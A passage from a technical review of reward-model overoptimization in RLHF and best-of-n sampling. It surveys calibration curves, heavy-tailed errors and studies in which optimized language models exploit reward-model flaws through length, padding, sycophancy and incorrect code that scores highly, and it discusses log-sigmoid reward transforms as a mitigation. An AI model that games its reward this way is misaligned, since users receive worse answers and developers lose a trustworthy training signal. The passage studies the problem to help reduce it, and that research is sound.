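Quality itself can have a heavy tail, as when a few research ideas are worth far more than all the others. The expected quality at a high score then depends on whether quality or error has the heavier tail. If they are independent and follow the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, by symmetry, so the calibration curve is a straight line with slope one half. If both are normal with equal variances, responses that score 20 have qualities close to 10. If both instead follow a Student-t distribution, the curve is the same, but about half of those responses have a quality near 20 and half a quality near 0. The calibration curve doesn't show this added risk, which gives a risk-averse developer a reason to discount high scores.

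If quality has a heavier tail than the error, high scores mostly reflect quality. Suppose quality follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the error is standard normal. By Tweedie's formula, a high score s then overstates expected quality by about 4/s, so a score of 20 is only about 0.2 points too high.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. In most cases, the standard deviation of quality was twice that of the error. With normal error, quality kept rising. With log-normal or Student-t errors, it usually peaked around n = 100 to 1,000 and then declined. The peak came much later when quality had 10 degrees of freedom and the error had 5. When the error followed a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never improved quality appreciably.

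Statisticians worked out much of this decades earlier, while studying conflicts between observations and prior information. In 1973 Dawid gave conditions under which a sufficiently extreme outlier ends up having no influence on a Bayesian analysis, and in 1979 O'Hagan gave alternative conditions that are easier to check. Here the prior is the distribution of quality among the base policy's responses, and the observation is the score. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of such results. Models built on normal distributions typically give a compromise between the prior and the observation, even when the compromise is far from both. In heavy-tailed models, one source typically loses some or all of its influence as the conflict grows. The theory covers fairly simple models, and O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that it doesn't extend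 to models as complex as those in routine use.

### Errors of uneven size

Expected quality can fall as the score rises, even when every error is normal and averages zero at each level of quality. Suppose half the answers to a maths problem are right, with quality 1, and the rest are wrong, with quality 0. The error has a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 2 then has a 69% chance of being right. The chance drops to 60% at a score of 3, 37% at 4 and 12% at 5. A developer who keeps only answers scoring about 5 would do far worse than one who picks at random.

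Gui and colleagues call this effect "scale beats shift". The log-density of a normal error of size x with standard deviation σ is roughly −x²/(2σ²), so the advantage of a larger σ grows with the square of the score, while the advantage of higher quality grows only in proportion to the score. They prove that as the score rises, expected quality approaches the quality level with the largest σ. This helps the developer if the best responses have the largest errors. But a reward model may well be least reliable on the worst responses, such as strange text unlike anything in its training data, and then the highest scores go to those responses.

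In their simulations where noise shrank as quality rose, the selected response's quality peaked and then fell as n increased to 512 at four of the six noise levels. In the worst case, the selected response was worse than a random one. In another case where quality fell, the score ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't rule out the problem.

Making a reward model more accurate can make its high scores less trustworthy. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 get normal error with a variance of 4, and all others get no error. A score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a huge error than from a response of quality 10, because responses that good are so rare. Expected quality is about 0.88 at a score of 2, 0.29 at 4 and 0.56 at 10. If every response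 had error with a variance of 4, expected quality at a score of 10 would be 2. Kwa and colleagues say that expected quality approaches 0 as the score rises. It actually approaches 1, because very high scores under normal error come mostly from the best of the mediocre responses. The example still shows that expected quality may not grow without limit, even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every quality.

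If the error is not independent of quality, selecting for high scores can also do worse than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an example in which the score is right on average at every quality level, yet selecting for ever higher scores lowers expected quality without limit. In this example, worse responses can have larger errors, and an overestimate is as likely as an underestimate of the same size. Selecting for high scores keeps the huge overestimates and excludes the underestimates that would balance them.

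Dependence between error and quality isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse jointly normal quality and error that may be correlated. If quality varies more than the error, expected quality still rises linearly with the score, and the correlation between quality and error changes only the slope. Among the highest-scoring responses, however, the correlation between score and quality shrinks toward zero because the scores are close together. A low correlation there therefore doesn't show that the calibration curve has gone flat.

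In their other case, quality is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger for worse responses. As the score rises, average quality falls toward its minimum of zero, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. If the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x², responses scoring above 100 have an average quality of about 0.0001. If it falls like 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. Errors that large are rarer with a lighter tail, but in this model they are also more closely tied to very poor responses.

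Kwa and colleagues also use dependence between error and quality to explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed scores, and light-tailed error that is independent of quality shouldn't cause a fall. They suggest that responses with large errors may have features that make them worse. They also allow that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a stronger search would reveal heavy tails in the open models.

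## Measurements of true quality at the top of the score range

A reward model's calibration curve can stay straight, level off or turn down, depending on the model's errors, so its shape has to be measured. One way is to grade a fixed pool of responses and compare the high scorers with the rest, which estimates the curve directly. Another is to plot a language model's average true quality against its average proxy score during optimization. This second plot can bend even if the base policy's calibration curve is straight, because reinforcement learning can change which responses reach a given score.

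### Proxy scores against a gold model

Making such a plot with human graders would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the graders with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. They used the gold model to label pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

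Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the average gold score relative to the base policy's, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

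The formulas also give how far past the peak the gains disappear. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For example, if quality peaked at n = 19, it would return to the base policy's level at about n = 8,000. For reinforcement learning, the gains disappear at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

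Both curves start to flatten long before they fall. The proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so each further point of proxy score came with a smaller gain in gold score, and finally with a loss. Regression to the mean with independent normal errors would have kept the gold score at a fixed fraction of the proxy score, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a relation that holds among ordinary responses fails among unusual ones. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

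An extra sample in best-of-n changes the outcome only if it outscores the current winner, so if higher-scoring responses were always at least as good on average, extra samples could never lower expected quality. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve can turn down only if expected quality falls somewhere as a response's rank among the answers to its prompt rises. The curve did turn down in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so some of the highest-scoring responses must have been worse on average than responses that scored lower. A concave calibration curve that keeps rising would not have discounted those scores enough.

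The constant β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, which makes the peak later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

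These experiments date from 2022, and their proxies are small by current standards. The labels were also unusually clean, because they always favored the response that the gold model scored higher. People are less consistent, and what they choose can differ from what they want. The experiments established that gains in true quality can slow and then reverse as the proxy score rises, and how both effects change with scale. But a developer can't use these results to determine where either effect begins for a current reward model.

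### When people judge the responses

Human judgements from the same year show a milder pattern. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. On held-out comparisons, the reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that the gap between two responses' scores accurately predicted how often people would prefer the higher-scoring one. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

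Accuracy dropped, however, when Bai and colleagues considered only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and it dropped further as they raised the threshold. This is weaker evidence of a bend than it seems. Good responses may be harder to tell apart, and the training data contained fewer of them, but two high-scoring responses also tend to have similar scores, which would lower accuracy on its own. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model picks the preferred response 88% of the time when the scores differ by two points, but only 62% when they differ by half a point. A cleaner test would compare accuracy on pairs with the same score difference at different points on the scale.

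Bai and colleagues split their human preference comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against one of the two. Early in this training, the two reward models agreed closely about the language model's progress. Later, the reward model not used for this training gave lower scores than the other, though larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The two reward models in each pair might share the same flaws, so the gap between their scores may understate how far the scores had drifted from true quality.

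Crowdworkers also compared versions of the language model from different points in training. The language model improved significantly, but the crowdworkers' ratings didn't match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the kind of text the language model wrote.

In one early case, the top of the score range caused problems for some prompts and not others. Language models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data often gave exaggerated answers to even mildly sensitive prompts, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the upper edge of the training data, while their scores on helpfulness prompts were still in the normal range. Crowdworkers had built the harmlessness data by picking the *more harmful* of two responses, so it contained few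 excellent replies to harmful requests, and a bare refusal was enough for a very good score.

New data can raise the score at which a reward model becomes unreliable. About once a week, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons of responses from their improved language models and added them to the training data. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model whose reward model had learned from a mixture of old and new comparisons. The final reward model was still less accurate on responses from the improved models. It was right on 74% of comparisons from the original language model, 70% of those involving best-of-n samples, and 67% of those from models trained by reinforcement learning.

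### Score levels where quality stops following

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares reward model scores, converted to a 0-to-1 scale that can be read as a predicted win rate, with win rates judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The two agree up to about 0.8, and above that the relation weakens. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a predicted win rate of 0.8 corresponds to a raw score only 1.4 points above that of the comparison response, and 0.95 corresponds to a lead of 2.9 points.

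Win rates can't exceed 100%, so they would level off as the raw score rises even if the reward model were perfect. This comparison is between two probabilities, so that ceiling alone doesn't explain the change at 0.8. But the judge is a language model and may share some of the reward model's preferences, in which case the relation with human judgements could weaken below 0.8.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the "proxy point", their term for the score at which quality peaks. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged several other automatic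 measures of wording and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, this average rose and then fell.

They then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both rewards together. Predicted quality was highest at reward levels that differed from the peaks found for each reward alone. The best level for one reward therefore depended on the level of the other, and a cap chosen from single-reward runs would have been set at the wrong level. The study used a small model, no human ratings and rewards that were not learned from preferences, so it provides little evidence about how common such peaks are. It does give developers a reason to measure a cutoff under the same combination of rewards that they intend to use.

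### Tail tests on two reward models

If heavy-tailed errors caused the falls, the scores should usually be heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues checked for this in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

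Kwa and colleagues examined histograms of the reward models' scores and plotted the scores against the normal and exponential distributions. They also used the Hill estimate, which averages how far the logarithms of the largest values lie above the logarithm of a cutoff. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate settles near a constant as the cutoff rises. For Starling's scores on Llama's text, the estimate never settled, and the other plots looked approximately normal. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens also looked normal. Only Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's and an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. A separate search for unusually high-scoring inputs found only small gains, on text the base policy would almost never write.

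Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because a heavy-tailed error would normally make the score heavy-tailed too. But 16,000 samples are too few to measure events much rarer than one in 16,000. Even if the errors are light-tailed, ruling out a fall in true quality requires further assumptions, in particular that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are.

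Later results support them. Starling 7B-alpha, which had mostly passed the tail tests, was one of the two worst performers in Gui and colleagues' study of public answer pools. An OpenAssistant model had also mostly passed, and one of the same size, apparently the same model, produced the clearest failure in a separate best-of-n study.

### Public answer pools

Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public dataset with 32 answers to each question from four language models. Its five tasks are mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. Every answer comes with a correctness grade and scores from 13 reward models, which makes 65 pairings of task and reward model. For each pairing, they compared the four highest-scoring answers to each question with all 32.

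In 59 of the 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, the top eighth was at least as good as the average. The other six were all on MBPP+, a coding task, where the top eighth was worse than average for nearly half of the reward models. As a check, Gui and colleagues also tried a scorer that rewards only length, and its top eighth was worse than average on all five tasks.

For four of the six failures, the reward model ranked the correct program above the incorrect one less than half the time, and for the other two only slightly more than half. Most of the failures were therefore not cases where a reliable score became unreliable at the top of its range. The table gives the figures in percentage points.

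| Reward model on MBPP+ | Correct programs ranked above incorrect ones | Top eighth compared with average | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |

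A best n of 1 means that picking a program at random worked better than using the reward model to choose one. Only Eurus met Gui and colleagues' statistical standard for a rise followed by a fall. Applying an increasing function to the reward score, concave or not, doesn't improve best-of-n for any of these models, because the programs stay in the same order. The models need to score code more accurately. Larger size didn't prevent the problem either, since Nemotron had it despite being by far the largest of the six.

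The incorrect programs near the top of the score range were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, more likely to parse and to include a description of the function, and less likely to contain examples or assertions. This fits the idea that the reward model's errors depend on features of the response, though Gui and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the high scores.

The same reward model could also be useful for one language model and harmful for another. The eighth of Llama 3 8B's programs that Eurus scored highest was 13 points better than average, while the top eighth of Claude 3 Haiku's programs was about 13 points worse. For the other five reward models, the difference from average also changed sign depending on which language model had written the programs, so a developer can't safely reuse a calibration curve measured on another model's output.

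A simple accuracy check would have caught nearly all of this. Gui and colleagues tested which statistics, measured on half of the questions, predicted that a cap on n would improve results on the other half. Given one case where a cap helped and one where it didn't, the quality of the top eighth identified the right case 98.3% of the time. Overall rank accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. The spread of the scores' upper tail was right only 35.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A cap clearly helped in only nine of the 130 cases, too few to tell which of the two good predictors is better.

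Rank accuracy can miss a fault confined to the very top of the score range, so it helps to look there. In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer with and without the question. Only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and scoring condition showed a statistically supported fall in correctness. When Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the question, correctness peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256.

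The failure may have come from a change in the chat format, since the failing version put the answer in place of the user's message. The evidence doesn't suggest that the missing question was the cause. When Gui and colleagues replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the usual format, the top 1% of answers was again about 5 points better than average, as it had been with the real question. Length doesn't explain the failure either, because the top answers in the failing version were shorter than the rest.

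### How common a bend is, and how common a fall

Best-of-n with much larger samples gives similar results. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied four reward models to answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini, with n = 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH |
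|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Best-of-n ended below the base policy only with the smallest reward model, clearly on GSM8K and by about the margin of error on MMLU. Where it ended above the base policy, it could still have fallen from an earlier peak. A selection method that Huang and colleagues designed to resist overoptimization beat best-of-n in several of the other pairings (18.4% to 15.4% for Gemma-RM on MATH, for example), but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

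True quality therefore seems to fall only uncommonly at high scores when developers use a reasonably accurate reward model to choose among answers to checkable questions, though such falls are common for code with the reward models in PPE. It is much more common for gains in quality to shrink as the score rises. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves bend this way for every size of proxy reward model, Bai and colleagues' scores rose ahead of independent measures late in training, and the relationship in the 2025 comparison with DeepSeek-V3 weakens at 0.8.

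Gui and colleagues' results on GSM8K also suggest a bend. With the question included, all four reward models did best at an n between 12 and 24, and correctness was less than a percentage point lower at n = 256. If scores are normally distributed, going from n = 24 to n = 256 raises the winner's score by about 0.9 standard deviations, but here correctness did not improve. On the harder MATH-500 problems, two of the four kept improving to n = 160 or beyond. We would expect this pattern if quality has a ceiling and reaches it sooner on easy problems.

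The rarity of falls in these pools doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, whose 2026 survey describes reward hacking as "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", meaning that a single score can't capture everything people value. The survey is about strong optimization, and best-of-32 is weak, with a KL divergence of only 2.5. Reinforcement learning usually moves the language model much further, although Gao and colleagues warn that it also uses far more KL divergence for the same change in quality, so the two methods are hard to compare. Falls still occur in training. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the raw score began to exploit the reward model after 1,600 steps and collapsed after 2,500.

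It is much less certain how often true quality falls on open-ended requests. The answer pools and the n = 8,192 experiments use questions with checkable answers, and of the studies described here, only Bai and colleagues' had people judge the optimized output. Essays and personal advice leave more room for padding, flattery and misplaced confidence, so the low rate of falls on maths problems may not apply to them.

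## The score as the probability that a response is acceptable

A developer without graded responses can't measure where the calibration curve bends. In their 2024 work on transforming rewards, Wang and colleagues derive a concave curve without such data by defining what training should achieve. They want the language model to write what the base policy would have written, given that the response is good. They then ask which utility makes KL-penalized training do this.

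### From a definition of "good" to a utility

Suppose every response is either good or not, and let P(good | y) be the chance that response y is good. A developer could sample from the base policy, have a judge accept or reject each response, and keep the accepted ones. By Bayes' rule, each response would appear among the accepted ones in proportion to

π₀(y) · P(good | y)

If one response has an 80% chance of being acceptable and another has a 40% chance, keeping only acceptable responses doubles the odds of the first relative to the second.

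The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the base policy's probabilities by exp(u(y)/β). With β = 1, it matches the filtered distribution if exp(u(y)) equals P(good | y), so the right utility is

u(y) = log P(good | y)

For other values of β, this utility multiplies the base policy's probabilities by P(good | y)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, this is equivalent to keeping only responses that ten independent judges all accept.

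The Bayesian reading of KL-penalized training is older. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy as a prior and the raw score as the log-likelihood that a response is "optimal". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the conditions developers want to impose through RLHF usually don't call for maximizing a reward without limit. The curve flattens because of what Wang and colleagues count as good, not because of the Bayesian reading by itself. Any utility with a maximum can serve as the log-probability of some event. If that log-probability rises one-for-one with the raw score, a response seven points below the best possible one is "optimal" less than a thousandth as often.

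If annotators label single responses as good or bad, a reward model trained on those labels learns the log-odds that a response is good, and P(good | y) is sigmoid(r(y)). Preference pairs give no such absolute probability. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

u(y) = log sigmoid(r(y) − r_ref)

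where r_ref is the reference response's score.

### The shape of the log-sigmoid curve

In the earlier example, the responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time have scores 2.3 points apart. With β = 1, the raw score multiplies the odds of the better response by about 10, while the new utility multiplies them by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.01. Two responses that would beat the reference 0.1% and 1% of the time also have scores 2.3 points apart, but there both utilities multiply the odds by about 10.

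The slope of the log-sigmoid curve equals the chance that the reference would win. The table compares this slope with that of the probability, since a developer could also use the probability as the utility. The raw score has a slope of 1 everywhere.

| Score minus reference score | Chance of beating the reference | Log of that chance | Slope of the log | Slope of the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
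| −4 | 2% | −4.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The log-sigmoid curve is almost a straight line well below the reference, where each point counts nearly in full, and almost flat well above it. A response's chance of beating the reference can't exceed 100%, so with β = 1 training can at most double the model's odds of producing that response rather than the reference. If a response exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 12 points above the reference, training on the raw score with the same β would multiply those odds by about 163,000. The cap rises as the KL penalty weakens, to about 1,000-fold with β = 0.1.

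### Choosing the reference response

The reference has to depend on the prompt, because Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts have no common zero. When Wang and colleagues used a reference score of zero for every prompt, results were worse than with the raw score. Subtracting a prompt-specific reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, because a shift that is constant within each prompt cancels out.

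For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. A stock reply can't serve as a standard for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the base policy and used the 85th percentile of the scores. To avoid repeating the sampling for new prompts, they trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the 85th percentile is about one standard deviation above the mean. They advise choosing a reference score that represents a good response, that the language model can reach, and at which the reward model's scores are still meaningful.

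Suppose the base policy's responses to a prompt score between 4 and 6. With β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the best response over the worst by 7.4. Training on the log-sigmoid with a reference score of 5.5 lowers that factor to 3.4. A reference score that is too low stops improvement early. At 0, for example, the factor is only 1.02, so training barely improves the responses. If the reference score is too high, the problems of the raw score return because there is almost no discount. At 10, the factor is 7.3.

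A fixed reference also gets easier to beat as training proceeds. Once most responses score well above the base policy's 85th percentile, they lie on the flat part of the curve. That is the right outcome if the 85th percentile was good enough, but if it was only the best a weak base policy could manage, the developer needs a higher reference.

### Probability or its logarithm

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* uses the probability itself, sigmoid(r − r_ref), as the utility, with reference responses sampled from the model at the start of training. This curve is convex below the reference and concave above it, so it discounts gains among very poor responses as well as very good ones. The paper's main reason for using it is stable training, since the utility always stays between 0 and 1 and the slope is steepest at the reference, where the language model starts.

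KL-penalized training maximizes the average utility. If the utility is P(good), that average is the share of responses that are good, so training yields the largest share of good responses for a given KL divergence. Using log P(good) instead reproduces the filtered distribution, in which responses with almost no chance of being good are very rare.

For example, suppose the base policy produces three kinds of response equally often, and their chances of being good are 1%, 50% and 99%. The table compares the two utilities at the same KL divergence, 0.42.

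| Utility | Responses with a 1% chance | Responses with a 50% chance | Responses with a 99% chance | Good responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Log-probability, β = 1 | 0.7% | 33% | 66% | 82% |
| Probability, β = 0.36 | 5% | 19% | 76% | 85% |

The probability gives more good responses overall, but also seven times as many hopeless ones.

If a response is either acceptable or not, expected utility theory favours using the probability that it is acceptable rather than the logarithm of that probability. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers a deployed system that gains 1 from showing an acceptable response and loses c from showing an unacceptable one. If q is the probability that a response is acceptable, the expected payoff from showing it is q − c(1 − q), which is linear in q. A developer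 with these payoffs therefore has no reason to take the logarithm of q. The case for the logarithm depends on wanting the filtered distribution itself, perhaps because it keeps more of the base policy's variety among acceptable responses.

The logarithm is also far more sensitive than the probability to rare, very low scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which a labeler nearly always prefers responses that agree with the user, even though they have a lower average reward than the others. Suppose 98% of the agreeing responses score 5 points above the reference and 2% score 300 points below it. Their average probability of beating the reference is 97%, but their average log-probability is about −6, far below the −0.69 of a response that equals the reference. This penalty is useful if the low-scoring responses really are disastrous, but its size is nearly arbitrary.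 A response that scores 20 points below the reference would already lose essentially every comparison, so annotators' choices can't show whether it should score −20 or −300.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with its percentile, the share of the base policy's own responses to the same prompt that score lower. Using the percentile as the utility maximizes the win rate against the base policy for a given KL divergence, with the reward model as judge. Using the percentile's logarithm reproduces best-of-n with n = 1 + 1/β, because best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by its percentile to the power n − 1.

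With this reference, the choice between the two hardly affects the win rate. Best-of-4 beats a single response from the base policy 80% of the time, and no policy with the same KL divergence can beat it more than 80.4% of the time. Percentiles depend only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that Bradley–Terry scores lack a common zero or exactly how they are spaced. But the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100% for every prompt, so training pushes as hard toward the top percentile when a user asks for the capital of France, where the scores differ mostly by noise, as when a user asks for a short story.

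### Agreement and the size of an improvement

Even with a good reference, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 91% of annotators would choose the response with a 99.9% win rate over the one with a 99% win rate, since their scores are 2.3 points apart. So the formula doesn't imply that people would hardly notice the difference, as Wang and colleagues suppose. If annotators actually split evenly, the score overstates the difference. If 91% do choose the higher-scoring response, the difference may still be trivial, like a corrected spelling error. Either possibility would justify a discount, but the two win rates don't show that either is true.

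A large improvement can also produce the same win rates. Suppose a user describes chest pain. The reference response gives general information about the heart, a second response also lists the likely causes, and a third adds that the user should call an ambulance. The second might beat the reference 99% of the time and the third 99.9%. The log-sigmoid would give the two nearly equal values, even if only the third would save the user's life.

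Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which the mistake affects the choice between whole models. One model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units. Another makes small improvements on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. Counting wins favours the second model two to one. They prove that no method using only such comparisons can always find the model the developer would prefer. The log-sigmoid uses only comparisons, so the result applies to it too.

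The amounts annotators said they would pay show how widely improvements can vary in size. In one pair, one response listed common data structures, while the other was only a spreadsheet error message. The stated value of the better response was 6.34. In another pair, both responses explained "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative, and the stated value was only 0.13. According to Whitfill and Slocum, the Bradley–Terry model implies that such values follow a logistic distribution, but the stated values were more concentrated around the centre and had thinner tails.

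A different interpretation of the same formula supports the raw score. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) assumes that annotators have an implicit probability distribution over responses and choose between two responses in proportion to their probabilities. The raw score is then the logarithm of this distribution, plus a constant. With β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the base policy by the annotators' distribution, so the factor of ten between the two responses is correct. The preference data fit both interpretations equally well, so the choice between them depends on whether the developer wants responses that meet a standard or responses in proportion to how strongly annotators favour them.

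Beating a reference response is also only a rough test of acceptability. A response identical to an acceptable reference beats it only half the time, and if the reference answer to a maths problem is wrong, a response can beat it and still be wrong. Where acceptability is clearly defined, labelling each response on its own avoids both problems. Gans recommends training a scorer to estimate the probability of acceptability directly and leaving the trade-offs to a later decision rule. The developer can then change how heavily the rule penalises unacceptable responses without retraining the scorer.

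Even an accurate probability of acceptability doesn't measure how good the acceptable responses are. Suppose one response is certain to be acceptable but ordinary, and another has a 95% chance of being acceptable and a 50% chance of being outstanding. The probability of acceptability and its logarithm are both higher for the first, however valuable an outstanding response would be. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a response's score as a probability distribution instead of a single number, and derives Bradley–Terry as a special case. With a distribution over several grades of quality, a developer could assign each grade its own value.

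### When the formula gives the wrong probability

The log-sigmoid curve relies on two approximations that *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* identifies in RLHF. The first is that scores for individual responses can replace preferences between pairs. The second is that the reward model still works on responses unlike its training data.

On ordinary responses, the probabilities can be accurate. *WildReward* (2026) converts score differences into probabilities with a sigmoid, fitting its slope and offset on half of a benchmark. On the other half, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average. A developer can use the same method to correct a reward model whose score differences are consistently too large. But a small average error on benchmark pairs is little evidence that the probabilities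 are accurate for an optimized language model's highest-scoring responses. In the comparison with DeepSeek-V3's judgements, predicted win rates became unreliable above about 0.8.

The log-sigmoid greatly reduces the effect of errors at high scores. Suppose the reward model gives a response a 99.9% chance of beating the reference, but the true chance is 20%. With β = 1, the log-sigmoid gives the response five times the weight it should have, whereas the raw score gives it about 4,000 times the weight an accurate raw score would. The log-sigmoid doesn't help at low scores. If the reward model predicts 1% and the true chance is 0.1%, both utilities give the response ten times too much weight.

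Training a scorer to predict success directly doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities either. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, which score partial solutions by how likely they are to lead to a correct answer. These models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially on harder problems and when a weaker language model was writing the solution. A partial solution's chance of success can depend on which language model finishes it, but the process reward models don't account for this. After calibration, the errors averaged close to zero.

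A more serious problem arises if the probability of a good response falls as the score rises. As the earlier maths example with errors of uneven size showed, this happens when the scores of incorrect responses vary more than those of correct ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that correct responses had higher average scores in the reward models it examined, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. In that case the argument from Bayes' rule still holds, but the log-sigmoid is the wrong estimate of log P(good). The developer should use the measured share of good responses at each score, even where that share falls as the score rises.

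Gans gives an example in which even a bounded reward goes wrong. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature.

| Response | Base policy's probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The reward correlates positively with acceptability under the base policy, but optimizing it too strongly lowers acceptability. Average acceptability is 74% before training. When the reward itself is the utility, the average rises to 82% with β = 0.1, then drops to 78% with β = 0.01 and 55% with β = 0.005. As β approaches zero, the policy comes to produce only the third response, and the average falls to 40%. Taking the logarithm of the reward slightly shrinks the third response's lead over the first, relative to the first's lead over the second. But the third response still has the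 highest utility, so strong enough optimization still selects it.

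## Where a concave curve changes the outcome, and what training with one has shown

A concave curve changes the outcome of KL-penalized training. It also matters when a developer averages scores over prompts or adds scores from several reward models. It doesn't change which response best-of-n sampling returns with a single reward model.

### Where the curve has no effect

Let Q(q) be the average true quality of responses at percentile q of the scores for a prompt, with q running from 0 to 1. All n samples fall below percentile q with probability qⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n·qⁿ⁻¹. This gives an identity that Gui and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

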